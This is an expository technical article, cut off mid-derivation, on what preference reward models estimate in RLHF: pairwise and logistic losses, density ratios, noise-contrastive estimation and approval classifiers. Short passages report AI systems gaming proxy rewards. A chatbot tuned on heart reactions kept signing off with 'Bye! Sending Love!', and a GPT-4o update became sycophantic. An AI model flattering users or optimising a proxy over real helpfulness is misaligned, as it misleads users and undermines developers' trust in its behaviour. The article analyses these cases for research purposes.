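# What a Preference Reward Model Actually Estimates

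## Reward models and the question of what they measure

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers train it on preference labels from people or other AI systems, then treat the number as a measure of how good the response is. Reward models became widespread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the first release of ChatGPT, and remain a standard tool for turning a text predictor into an assistant.

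With enough data, a reward model converges to some statistical property of its labels, none of which records quality directly. That property depends on how the developers collected the labels.

### From sampled responses to a trained policy

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides RLHF into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting preference data and fitting a reward model to it, and then optimising the language model against the reward model.

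In the middle step, developers first sample responses to a set of prompts from one or more language models. The distribution they sample from is called the response pool, written $q$. Annotators or an AI judge then label the responses. The scorer is usually a language model with a new final layer, which replaces the one that predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word). The new layer converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number.

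In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers do not let this run freely. They penalise the policy for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model they started from. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

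The first term is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses the new policy writes, and $\beta$ sets its price. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the standard proof that the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

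Suppose there are only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and one scores 1.5 higher than the other. The optimal policy produces the higher-scoring response 82% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 95% of the time with $\beta=0.5$. Because these probabilities depend on the size of the gap between the scores, a reward model needs to do more than rank responses correctly.

Companies rarely rely on a single reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on several signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and notes that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Reward models are also used outside training, for instance in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

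### Two loss functions

Most reward models learn from pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, assumes that each response has a score and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training then minimises the negative log-probability of the choices that annotators made. For a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

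$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.70.

Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 10.5, but the difference is still 1.5 and the loss is still 0.20. An amount added to the score of every response to one prompt is called a prompt constant. The pairwise loss does not constrain it, so it can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 12 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not mean that the first response is better. The constant does not affect policy training either. In the formula for $\pi^*$, it multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. GRPO,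 a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, scores a group of responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's average, which removes any prompt constant, as Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*.

The second loss applies to single responses. An annotator marks a response approved ($a=1$) or disapproved ($a=0$), and the network's output $s(x,y)$ goes through the same function $\sigma$ to give a predicted probability of approval:

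$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}=-a\log\sigma\big(s(x,y)\big)-(1-a)\log\big(1-\sigma(s(x,y))\big).$$

This is the logistic loss, also called binary cross-entropy. A network trained this way is an approval classifier, and its output $s$ is a logit, the log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$ of the approval probability $p$. A response with an 80% chance of approval has odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of $\log 4\approx 1.39$. A 50% chance gives a logit of 0, and a 20% chance gives −1.39. The logistic loss fixes the level of the scores as well as their differences, so adding 10 to every score is no longer harmless. It would turn the 80% prediction into 99.999% and, if the response was disapproved, raise the loss from 1.6 to 11.4.

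The pairwise loss and the logistic loss both apply the function $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to a margin $m$. The margin is $r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)$ in the pairwise loss, and in the logistic loss it is $s$ for an approved response and $-s$ for a disapproved one. A programmer can swap one loss for the other in a few lines of code, and those lines don't show where the labels came from.

### The estimand, and three ways to miss

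An estimand is the quantity that a statistical procedure estimates, as distinct from the number it produces. A reward model's estimand is what the network would converge to with unlimited data and a flexible enough architecture. Similarly, the estimand of a telephone poll that reaches only landlines is opinion among people with landlines. Ten thousand more calls would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to national opinion.

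A researcher can use the same logged comparisons for different estimands, such as a latent score for each response or only a win rate, the probability that a response beats one drawn at random from the response pool. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) targets this kind of win rate, comparing best-of-N responses with ordinary ones, and notes that it is well defined without the Bradley–Terry assumption. The latent score needs that assumption to be well defined. In causal inference, *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) calls aiming at the wrong quantity "estimand misspecification" and warns that it can lead researchers to badly misread their data.

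For a reward model the distinction takes the form of a simple identity. Write $u$ for the quality that the developers care about, $r^*$ for the estimand, $r_{\mathcal F}$ for the closest that the chosen network can come to $r^*$, and $\hat r$ for the model they actually end up with. Once prompt constants are out of the way and everything is on a common scale (which is already asking a lot),

$$\hat r-u=(\hat r-r_{\mathcal F})+(r_{\mathcal F}-r^*)+(r^*-u).$$

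The first difference comes from too little data, and more labels shrink it. The second arises when the network cannot represent the target, which *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines as the case where no setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward. More labels do not help there, but a better architecture might. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) makes the same split for language models used to estimate human answers, separating a sampling term that vanishes as the data grow from an offset that remains.

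The third difference, between the estimand and quality, comes from having the wrong target, and it is the main subject here. Neither more labels nor a larger network reduces it. The standard theory usually doesn't cover it either. Zhao organises the classical part of the field around approximation, optimisation and generalisation, which all concern how close a network gets to a target somebody has already chosen.

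A reward model can estimate its target well even when that target is a poor measure of response quality. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained at Meta to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart emoji, a "Love Reaction", on a response. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts recorded in live tests. This suggests that the classifier estimated its target well, though ten averages cannot show whether its score for any single response was accurate. Han and colleagues then added the score to the training of a new policy. At the heaviest weight they tried, hearts rose by 28% in live use, while the policy's scores for helpfulness and safety fell. They also report that too much optimisation produced models that kept closing with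 lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart as they end a warm conversation, so a farewell probably raises the chance of one. If so, training the classifier on more hearts would not have stopped it from scoring farewells highly.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become markedly more sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. Still, users in small-scale live tests had seemed to like the more sycophantic model.

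### Three ways of collecting the data

An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert shows several versions of the interface: an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, side-by-side answers inside ChatGPT, and a public leaderboard that allows ties. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer one response, but Lambert says almost everyone reduces this to chosen and rejected before training. The data reflect both the annotators' taste and the comparison distribution, which is how often each pair of responses came up for judgment.

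Approval data records a person's reaction to a single response, such as a thumbs up or a heart, without comparing it to another. Han and colleagues labelled every response without a heart as 0, so their negatives include answers that satisfied users who did not bother to react. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, and the researchers raised that share to 10% in the training data. *WildReward* (2026) uses a finer scale, sorting users' follow-up messages into four grades from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and takes the expected grade as the reward.

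**Separate sources.** The developer takes good responses from one source and bad ones from another, and labels each response by its source without anyone judging it. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a small student model to write like GPT-5-Chat, whose text they could sample but whose internal probabilities they could not see. They treated every GPT-5-Chat response as chosen and every student response as rejected, and fitted a scorer with the Bradley–Terry loss. The score served as the student's reward, and they refitted the scorer as the student changed. This worked well as a training method. Their 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 on the main test set, against the teacher's 51.7, with GPT-4o as the judge. A smaller student scored 47.9 with the logistic loss, compared with 48.9 with Bradley–Terry.

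*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes similar data. For part of the preference data, the developers took chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected responses from one with 0.6 billion. The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is very good, provided the chosen one is better in some informative way. The Olmo developers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which applies the pairwise loss to the language model's own probabilities instead of fitting a separate reward model. They also found that the larger model wrote longer responses, so length alone partly distinguishes the two sources. In robotics, *TAD* (2026) trains a classifier to separate a teacher's behaviour from a student's and uses its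 logit as the reward, but warns that this "measures learned teacher-likeness, not ground-truth task success".

Some datasets build pairs from judgments of single responses. For mathematics, developers often have a program check each answer and then pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. The loss is still pairwise, and Lambert's textbook classes the result as a Bradley–Terry model. The name describes the loss but doesn't specify where the data came from. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from this gap in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They take the distribution of pairs as given, rather than assuming that hidden scores generated the pairs, and work out what the loss extracts from it.

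The near-identical losses turn out to estimate different things:

| How the data arise | Usual loss | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator compares two responses | Bradley–Terry | A latent utility, up to a prompt constant, if the Bradley–Terry model holds |
| An annotator approves or disapproves one response | Logistic | The log-odds of approval |
| Good and bad responses come from separate sources | Either | The log of a density ratio (how much likelier the response is from one source than from the other), up to a constant |

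If 95 users in 100 would approve of the answer "Paris." to a question about the capital of France, an approval classifier should converge to a logit of $\log 19\approx 2.9$ for that answer. In an illustration from Lambert's lecture, an annotator prefers a longer answer that adds some history and the Eiffel Tower, so a model fitted to comparisons like that one would score "Paris." lower than the longer answer. If a teacher and a student write "Paris." equally often, the density ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, the same as for a wrong answer that they write equally often.

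## How a classifier recovers a ratio of two densities

A scorer trained to tell good responses from bad ones by their source estimates a density ratio. Call the two sets positives and negatives, and write $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the distributions they come from, so that the ratio for a response $y$ is $p_+(y)/p_-(y)$. (Text comes in discrete strings, so a density here is just a probability.)

Fitting a model to each set and dividing one by the other estimates this ratio poorly in practice, according to a review by Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2012), *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara (2026) give part of the reason in a paper on statistics for particle physics, *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation*. Two separately fitted densities can each pass many checks while their unrelated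 errors bias the ratio. A model that learns the ratio directly has less to represent, because whatever the two distributions share cancels. Distributions of text share a great deal. For example, good and bad answers to a question about France are mostly grammatical English about France.

### Bayes' rule and the sizes of the two sets

Take one prompt, and mix $n_+$ positives with $n_-$ negatives. A particular response $y$ should turn up about $n_+p_+(y)$ times among the positives and $n_-p_-(y)$ times among the negatives. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a copy of $y$ is a positive is

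$$P(+\mid y)=\frac{n_+\,p_+(y)}{n_+\,p_+(y)+n_-\,p_-(y)}.$$

Dividing by the probability that it is a negative removes the denominator. Taking logarithms then gives

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid y)}{P(-\mid y)}=\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}+\log\frac{n_+}{n_-}.$$

The left side is a logit, which is what a network trained with the logistic loss outputs. If a share $\eta$ of the copies of $y$ are positives and the network gives $y$ a probability $h$ of being positive, the average loss on those copies is $-\eta\log h-(1-\eta)\log(1-h)$. Its derivative with respect to $h$ is zero only at $h=\eta$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the logit converges to the log density ratio plus the log ratio of the set sizes.

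Suppose 30% of the positives and 10% of the negatives open with a one-line summary, and the classifier sees only this feature. With 1,000 responses in each set, 300 positives and 100 negatives have the summary, so the best output for such an answer is 300/400, or 0.75. With 9,000 negatives instead, the counts are 300 and 900, and the best output is 0.25. The density ratio is 3 in both cases, so the summary is still evidence that an answer is positive even when the output is 0.25. The logit falls from 1.10 to −1.10, a drop of 2.20, which is $\log 9$.

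The remaining answers make up 70% of the positives and 90% of the negatives, a ratio of 0.78. Their logit falls by the same 2.20, from −0.25 to −2.45, so the gap between the two kinds of answer stays at 1.35. With many prompts, the relevant set sizes are those for each prompt, so $\log(n_+/n_-)$ becomes a constant for each prompt.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

*Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) used this identity to solve an old problem in fitting probability models. Many models give each possible outcome a positive score, but the scores do not sum to one. Turning them into probabilities means dividing by their total over all outcomes, called the partition function. For images or text, there are usually far too many outcomes to compute this total. Ordinary maximum likelihood cannot treat the total as one more number to learn, because larger fitted "probabilities"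 always make the observed data look likelier, so they would grow without limit.

Their solution was to generate artificial data, which they called noise, from a distribution $p_n$ with a known formula, and to train a logistic classifier to separate the real data from the noise. If there are $\nu$ noise samples for each real one, the data density $p_d$ follows by rearranging the identity:

$$\log p_d(u)=\text{logit}(u)+\log p_n(u)+\log\nu.$$

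In the running example, if the noise distribution gives summary-first answers a probability of 10% and the ratio recovered from the classifier is 3, then those answers have a probability of 30% in the data.

In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) proved that with unlimited data the best-fitting density integrates to one without being constrained to. Inflated probabilities would make the classifier mistake noise for data, which raises the loss. The proof requires the noise distribution to cover every region where the data can fall. If the noise takes only negative values, for example, the classifier can't learn the density of data that take only positive ones.

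Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that is easy to sample, resembles the data and has a formula for its log-density, with as many noise samples as the computer can handle. When the noise has exactly the same distribution as the data and the model is already normalised, the mean squared error for large samples is $1+1/\nu$ times the lowest achievable, where $\nu$ is the number of noise samples per data point. One noise sample per data point gives twice the lowest error, and ten bring it to within 10%.

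### When nobody knows the negative distribution

In most preference data, $p_-$ has no formula. The rejected responses may come from several models, and annotators' choices determine which responses are rejected. A classifier can still learn the ratio, but without $p_-$ the ratio doesn't determine $p_+$. For example, the ratio is 3 both for a response that makes up 30% of the positives and 10% of the negatives and for one that makes up 0.003% of the positives and 0.001% of the negatives.

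A response can therefore score high even if it is rare among good responses. A response that makes up 1% of the positives and 0.01% of the negatives has a ratio of 100, so it outranks the summary-first answer even though it is thirty times rarer among the positives. The scorer also cannot generate good responses by itself. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara recover the target density by fitting a generative model with a computable density, drawing their negatives from that model, and multiplying the learned ratio by the model's density.

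A developer who draws the negatives from a single language model can compute their density. In the distillation work by Ye, Dong and colleagues, the negatives were the student's own responses, so adding the student's log-probability to the log ratio would, in principle, recover the teacher's log-probability up to a constant for each prompt.

Reinforcement learning makes the same correction implicitly when the negatives come from the reference policy. The reward is then $r=\log(p_+/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the formula for the optimal policy becomes

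$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{p_+}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$ this is exactly $p_+$, so the policy reproduces the distribution of the positives. A smaller $\beta$ makes the policy overshoot. If summary-first answers have a probability of 10% under the reference policy and 30% among the positives, the optimal policy writes them 62% of the time with $\beta=0.5$. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this arrangement, with the pretrained language model as the noise distribution and the new policy trained as part of the classifier.

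Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, handle unknown negatives differently. They assume that annotators sort the responses of a known reference model into preferred and unpreferred, with a share $t$ preferred. The reference distribution is then a mixture, $\pi_{\text{ref}}=t\,p_++(1-t)\,p_-$, and dividing by $p_+$ and rearranging gives

$$p_+=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{t+(1-t)\,p_-/p_+}.$$

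If half the responses are preferred ($t=0.5$), summary-first answers have a probability of 20% under the reference model. The denominator is $0.5+0.5/3$, or two thirds, so the formula gives 30%. This calculation doesn't require knowing $p_+$ or $p_-$ separately. It assumes that $t$ is the same for every prompt, which is implausible when some questions are much harder than others.

### Picking one positive out of a group

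A classifier can also learn the ratio by comparing responses with one another. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained networks on speech, images and text by having them pick the true continuation of a sequence out of a group of candidates. Their loss, InfoNCE, applies to any group with one positive and $N-1$ negatives. If the network gives response $y_j$ a positive score $f(y_j)$ and the positive is $y_i$, the loss is

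$$\mathcal{L}_N=-\log\frac{f(y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(y_j)}.$$

The best possible score again follows from Bayes' rule. If $y_i$ is the positive, the group has probability $p_+(y_i)\prod_{j\ne i}p_-(y_j)$. Write $\rho(y)=p_+(y)/p_-(y)$ for the density ratio. Dividing the probability for every candidate by the same product, $\prod_j p_-(y_j)$, leaves

$$P(y_i\text{ is the positive})=\frac{\rho(y_i)}{\sum_j\rho(y_j)}.$$

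So the best $f$ is proportional to the density ratio. In a group with one summary-first answer, whose ratio is 3, and two others with ratios of 0.78, the summary-first answer is the positive with probability $3/(3+0.78+0.78)$, or 66%. Multiplying every ratio by ten leaves this probability unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine the scale of $f$. Taking logarithms turns that scale into a constant added to every score for the same prompt.

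The number of negatives does not affect what $f$ converges to, but it limits the value the loss can reach. Researchers have often used that value to measure how strongly two variables depend on each other. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows why this estimate is too low. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between positives and negatives is 2 bits, the InfoNCE estimate can be at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64.

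With a single negative, writing $f=e^{r}$ turns the loss into

$$-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry loss. Chen and colleagues use the same reduction to show that direct preference optimisation is a special case of their own InfoNCE-style method. The derivation involves no annotator and no hidden utility. When Ye, Dong and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry scorer to teacher and student text, its estimand was the log density ratio between the two, plus a prompt constant.

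The derivation assumes that, for a given prompt, the positive and the negative are independent draws. That holds when the developer takes one response from each of two sources, but not when an annotator compares two responses, because whether a response is chosen depends on the one it is compared with. If the response pool holds equal numbers of type A and type B, and annotators who see one of each choose A 95% of the time, a scorer trained with the pairwise loss converges to a score gap of $\log 19$, or 2.94, between the types. If all the chosen responses then go in one set and all the rejected ones in another, A makes up only 72.5% of the chosen set and 27.5% of the rejected set, because half of the pairs contain two responses of the same type. A classifier trained on those sets converges to a gap of 1.94, so the two losses have different targets even with the same labels.

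### Fixing the scale

Ryu and colleagues remove the unknown scale from InfoNCE by adding groups that contain only negatives, together with an extra option, which they call an anchor, for "no positive here". In a group of $K$ responses, the probabilities are

$$P(y_i\text{ is the positive})=\frac{f(y_i)}{\nu+\sum_j f(y_j)},\qquad P(\text{none})=\frac{\nu}{\nu+\sum_j f(y_j)},$$

where $\nu$ sets how often the all-negative groups appear. Scaling every score now changes the predictions. For one summary-first answer and one other answer, with $\nu=1$, the correct probability of "none" is 21%. Scores ten times too large would give 2.6%, and the loss would penalise the mistake. With $K=1$ this is the ordinary classifier of noise-contrastive estimation, and with $\nu=0$ and at least two responses it is InfoNCE.

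A developer can also fix the scale after training by averaging the exponentiated scores over a sample of negatives for one prompt, which gives the unknown factor for that prompt. This works because the average density ratio over the negatives is always one, provided the negatives cover everything the positives do, since $\sum_y p_-(y)\,p_+(y)/p_-(y)=\sum_y p_+(y)=1$. In the example, $0.1\times3+0.9\times0.78$ comes to 1. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara normalise their ratios this way.

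Knowing the scale does not always help. In experiments by Ryu and colleagues, the anchor made estimates of statistical dependence much more accurate but did not improve performance on the tasks people usually train such networks for. Policy optimisation does not need the scale either, because prompt constants cancel out.

### Classification or ranking

A classifier has to get the level of its scores right on every prompt, whereas a ranking loss needs only the differences within each prompt. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, worked out what this costs. They consider models of the form

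$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s(x,y)\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the partition function for context $x$. In next-word prediction, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next word.

All the candidates in a ranking group share one context, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Ma and Collins prove that the ranking form converges to the right conditional distribution if some setting of the network's parameters produces that distribution, however $Z(x)$ varies and even with only one negative per positive. The classification form also requires that some such setting keep $Z(x)$ constant across all contexts, so the network must be able to build the normalisation into its scores.

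They give a small example where this assumption fails. Two prompts are equally common, and each has the same two possible answers, A and B. On prompt 1 the true probabilities are 25% for A and 75% for B, and on prompt 2 both are 50%. The negatives are half A and half B on both prompts. The network has one adjustable score for A on prompt 1 and one shared score for the other three cases. These two scores can express the correct odds, 1 to 3 on prompt 1 and 1 to 1 on prompt 2, and training with the ranking form recovers them.

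The classification form has to match the density ratios themselves, which are 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B on prompt 1, and 1 for both answers on prompt 2. A shared score can't represent both 1.5 and 1, so the logistic loss is minimized when the ratio is 7/6 for all three cases that share the score. The odds of A to B on prompt 1 are then 3 to 7, which gives A a probability of 30% instead of 25%, and more data would not correct this. In the error decomposition from the introduction, this is the term $r_{\mathcal F}-r^*$, the error caused by limits on what the network can represent.

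Giving every context its own adjustable constant solves the problem but adds one parameter per context. In simulations, Ma and Collins found that the classification form with these constants became less accurate as the number of contexts grew from 100 to 400, while the ranking form was unaffected.

On real text, however, Ma and Collins found that classification did better than ranking. They trained recurrent networks to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured perplexity, where lower is better. With 1,600 negatives per positive, the smallest network reached 104.8 with classification and 110.6 with ranking, compared with 111.5 with maximum likelihood. They suggest that the network was flexible enough to absorb $Z(x)$. When they added a penalty that encouraged a constant $Z(x)$, ranking beat classification in the two larger networks, by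 79.8 to 82.5 and 75.0 to 75.7, but not in the smallest.

A modern reward model processes the whole prompt with a large language model, so it is much more like these networks than the one with two adjustable scores. The extra assumption is probably less of a problem for it, although it still has to learn the level for each prompt from data.

Leaving the level free can cause problems. In direct preference optimisation, the probability of the chosen response often falls during training, which the pairwise loss allows as long as the probability of the rejected response falls faster. Chen and colleagues say this happens because the loss doesn't depend on absolute values. Their classification-style alternative prevented the fall and did better on mathematics and coding. When they trained on responses with numerical ratings, their ranking-style version did slightly better on MT-Bench, a set of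 conversational questions graded by GPT-4. It scored 7.63, compared with 7.52 for the classification-style version and 7.34 for ordinary direct preference optimisation.

### Other losses with the same target

The logistic loss is one of many that recover a density ratio. Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, show that essentially any loss suited to estimating class probabilities will do. Sugiyama and colleagues had already brought many existing methods into a single family based on the Bregman divergence, which measures the gap between a convex curve $\phi$ and its tangent. For an estimate $\hat\rho$ of the true ratio $\rho$, it is

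$$B_\phi(\rho,\hat\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_-}\big[\phi(\rho)-\phi(\hat\rho)-\phi'(\hat\rho)(\rho-\hat\rho)\big].$$

A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents except where they touch, so the divergence is zero only when $\hat\rho=\rho$ wherever negatives can occur. We can minimise it without knowing $\rho$, using only samples from the two sets. Apart from a constant, $\rho$ enters only through the term $\phi'(\hat\rho)\rho$, and the average of that term over the negatives equals the average of $\phi'(\hat\rho)$ over the positives. Choosing $\phi(\rho)=\rho\log\rho-(1+\rho)\log(1+\rho)$ gives the logistic loss.

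With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, every choice of $\phi$ gives the same ratio. A limited network will make errors, and $\phi$ determines the ratios at which the loss penalizes them least. For small errors the divergence is roughly $\tfrac12\phi''(\rho)(\hat\rho-\rho)^2$, so $\phi''(\rho)$ weights the squared error. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (Zellinger, 2024) compares the losses in the table, where each weight is scaled to equal 1 at a ratio of 1.

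| Loss | Weight on errors at ratio $\rho$, up to a constant factor | At ratio 0.1 | At ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $1/(\rho(1+\rho))$ | 18 | 0.018 |
| Exponential, used in boosting | $\rho^{-3/2}$ | 32 | 0.032 |
| Kullback–Leibler | $1/\rho$ | 10 | 0.1 |
| Least squares | $1$ | 1 | 1 |

By this measure the logistic loss gives much more weight to errors at small ratios. But a reward is usually the logarithm of the ratio, and an error of 0.1 in the logarithm is an error of about 1 when the ratio is 10 and about 0.01 when it is 0.1. If we measure errors in the logarithm, and average over equal numbers of positives and negatives instead of over the negatives alone, the logistic weight is proportional to $\rho/(1+\rho)^2$. This weight is the same at ratios of 10 and 0.1, about a third of its value at 1. So when the logistic loss is used to estimate rewards, it gives the most weight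 to responses that are about equally common in the two sets, and little weight to either extreme. For least squares, the corresponding weight at a ratio of 10 is 18 times its value at 1.

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both favor the highest scores, so accuracy at the top extreme matters. Menon and Ong argue that a least-squares loss is useful when the top of a ranking has to be as accurate as possible. Zellinger goes further, using losses that give more weight to larger ratios. On average, these losses improved the choice of settings across 484 tasks in which a model had to adapt to a new kind of data, but none of the tasks involved training a reward model. Higuchi and Suzuki apply the Bregman framework to preferred and unpreferred text, using the logistic loss.

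Large ratios are also hard to estimate, whatever the loss. If a response makes up 1% of the positives and 0.01% of the negatives, a sample of 10,000 negatives will contain one copy of it on average. A loss that puts most of its weight on large ratios depends heavily on whether that copy appears in the sample.

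## What a classifier of approved and disapproved responses recovers

In approval data, the positives and negatives come from a single pool of responses, split by label. This links $p_+$ to $p_-$, and their density ratio becomes the odds of approval.

### From approval rates to a density ratio

Write $a(x,y)$ for the probability that an annotator approves of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The prompt's average approval rate over the pool $q$ is $m(x)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)$. By Bayes' rule, the approved and disapproved responses have the distributions

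$$p_+=\frac{q\,a}{m},\qquad p_-=\frac{q\,(1-a)}{1-m}.$$

The pool $q$ appears in both, so it cancels from the ratio:

$$\log\frac{p_+}{p_-}=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{m}{1-m}=\text{logit}\,a-\text{logit}\,m.$$

It survives only through $m$, which contributes a prompt constant.

Suppose half the pool is response A, which 90% of annotators approve of, and half is response B, which 50% approve of, so $m=0.7$. A makes up 64.3% of the approved responses and 16.7% of the disapproved ones, a ratio of 3.86. B makes up 35.7% and 83.3%, a ratio of 0.43. The formula gives the same ratios by dividing each response's approval odds (9 for A and 1 for B) by the pool's overall odds of 0.7/0.3.

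If A were only 10% of the pool, $m$ would be 0.54 and the ratios would be 7.67 and 0.85. Both ratios would have doubled, although nobody's opinion of either response would have changed. The gap between their logarithms would still be $\log 9$, or 2.20.

The output of a classifier trained on the labels as they arrive converges to $\text{logit}\,a$, which is 2.20 for A and 0 for B, rather than to this ratio. As the previous section showed, the classifier's logit also includes $\log(n_+/n_-)$. For each prompt, the two sets have sizes in the proportion $m$ to $1-m$, so this term adds $\text{logit}\,m$ back. If the developer first resamples the data so that every prompt has as many positives as negatives, the output converges to $\text{logit}\,a-\text{logit}\,m$ instead. Neither result holds when the negatives come from a different pool, because $q$ then no longer cancels.

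The pairwise loss can have the same target. If a developer pairs each approved response with a randomly chosen disapproved response to the same prompt, the two responses are independent draws from $p_+$ and $p_-$, and the score converges to $\text{logit}\,a$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

### What an approval probability averages over

The classifier's only inputs are the prompt and the response, so $a$ is an average over everything else that affects the label, such as who the annotator is, how carefully they read, their mood and their instructions. An approval rate of 90% can mean that nine people in ten always approve, or that everyone approves nine times in ten. The score is the same in both cases, although in the first, one user in ten is consistently unhappy. If only some users leave ratings, the average covers only those users.

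The classifier also averages approval rates across annotators before taking the logarithm, so disagreement pulls scores towards zero. If half the annotators approve of a response 99% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, $a$ is 74.5% and its logit is 1.07, whereas the average of the two groups' own logits is 2.30.

Under one simple model, the logit does measure value. Suppose an annotator perceives a response's value $u$ with some random error and approves if the result is above a threshold $\tau$. If the error has a logistic distribution with scale $s$, then

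$$\text{logit}\,a=\frac{u-\tau}{s}.$$

Stricter instructions raise $\tau$ and lower every score by the same amount. Careless annotators have a larger $s$, which shrinks the gaps between scores. Approval labels alone cannot confirm this model, because a different error distribution, with the values $u$ adjusted to match, would produce exactly the same approval rates.

Without such a model, a high logit means only that approval is nearly unanimous. A plain answer that 99% of users approve of has a logit of 4.60. An answer that 80% approve of has a logit of 1.39, even if some of those users found it far more valuable than the plain one. Raising approval from 98% to 99% adds about as much to the logit as raising it from 50% to 67%, although the first increase satisfies one more user in a hundred and the second satisfies seventeen more.

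When a program checks the answers, $a$ is 0 or 1 for each one, so the true logit is infinite. A trained network still gives finite scores, which then reflect its own uncertainty about whether an answer is correct.

### KTO and BCO

Two methods from 2024 train a language model on approval labels and, like direct preference optimisation (DPO), use the policy itself to score responses. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the policy's log-ratio to its reference acts as an implicit reward.

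Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based their loss on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. They define $u=\beta(\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})-z_0)$, where the reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference on average. With equal weights, the loss is $1-\sigma(u)$ for an approved response and $\sigma(u)$ for a disapproved one. For a response with approval probability $a$, the average is

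$$a\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)+(1-a)\,\sigma(u)=a+(1-2a)\,\sigma(u).$$

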